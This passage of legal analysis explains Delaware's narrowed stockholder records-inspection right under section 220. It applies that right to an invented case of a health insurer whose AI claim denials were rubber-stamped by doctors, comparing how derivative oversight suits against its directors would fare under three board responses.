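Shareholders' right to inspect corporate records comes from section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which the legislature narrowed in March 2025. Courts had previously let shareholders see emails when formal board records were not enough, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025). The statute now lists the records shareholders can inspect, and the most useful for an oversight claim are the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials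 that directors received in connection with actions they took. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", according to Mondaq's *Delaware's New DGCL Section 220 Amendments*.

This is a serious obstacle in a case about AI, because the best evidence may be in test results and engineers' messages that never reached the board. A bankruptcy trustee sued Teligent's leaders, and internal communications supported the claims against the officers. An ordinary shareholder would now have trouble getting messages like those.

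Two rulings help shareholders a little. In December 2025, in the first decision on the amended law, a magistrate ordered the company Unation to produce substitutes for core records that did not exist, according to A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision*. The ruling is weak authority because Unation did not appear in court. In March 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court decided 3–2 that judges may, in exceptional circumstances, consider evidence that emerges after a shareholder asks for records. Rosenello and Brown discuss the ruling in *Hindsight Is 20/20* (2026). It could matter when a shareholder asks for records on the suspicion that an AI system broke the law and a regulator confirms it months later.

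### An invented example: three boards at a health insurer

Suppose a Delaware health insurer uses AI to decide whether treatments are medically necessary. State law allows only a licensed doctor to refuse treatment on that ground. The insurer's doctors sign the system's refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and over two years the company wrongly denies 60,000 claims. The state fines it $90 million. A shareholder then brings a derivative suit against the company's nine directors. The company's charter has an exculpation clause. Any money from the suit would go to the company, not to the patients.

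The shareholder has not asked the board to sue, so the complaint must cast doubt on the impartiality of at least five of the nine directors, most likely by showing that each of the five faces a substantial likelihood of liability.

**If the board received no reports**, the shareholder would argue, as in *Marchand*, that the directors never set up a reporting system. The shareholder would ask for minutes, agendas and committee charters, hoping to find nothing in them about whether the company denied claims legally. If there were no minutes, the Unation ruling suggests that a court could order a substitute. The suit would probably survive, because handling claims is the insurer's central business and the state regulates it.

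The insurer's best defense would be that a committee regularly heard about the legality of claims decisions, even if nobody mentioned AI. Directors must try to monitor the risk, but they do not necessarily need a separate system for each technology that creates it. On that record, a judge might well dismiss the suit.

**The board receives warnings and does nothing.** The head of compliance sends all nine directors an audit reporting that doctors are not reading the files, that this breaks state law, and that managers have refused to change it. The minutes of the next four meetings never mention the subject. The shareholder would argue that the directors ignored a red flag, and would need the audit, proof of who received it and the later minutes. The company might argue that it need not hand over the audit because the board took no action on it. If the shareholder gets the audit, this is the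 strongest of the three cases and would very likely go forward.

Small changes to the facts could weaken the shareholder's case. If the audit went only to a committee of three, the shareholder would have trouble showing that five directors faced liability. If the audit reported that managers were already retraining the doctors, a judge might see it as another yellow flag. But minutes showing that the directors kept the system because it saved more than any likely fine would make their position much worse. The shareholder could then argue, as in the Massey case, that they knowingly broke the law for profit.

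**A board that acts on the warnings** gets the same audit, but orders doctors to read every file, hires an outside firm to recheck the refusals and asks for monthly reports. The repairs take eight months, and the company wrongly denies another 5,000 claims in the meantime. The shareholder would again have to argue that the board ignored red flags, and would need records showing that its response was a pretense. The board's papers would more likely show a real effort, and the judge could read them because the complaint draws on them. The judge would probably dismiss the suit, since Delaware courts do not second-guess how quickly or how well a board's remedy worked.

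The eight months are still a weakness, because the directors knew the system was unlawfully refusing treatment and left it running. They would be safer if they had switched it off the day they read the audit and sent every claim to a doctor until it was repaired.
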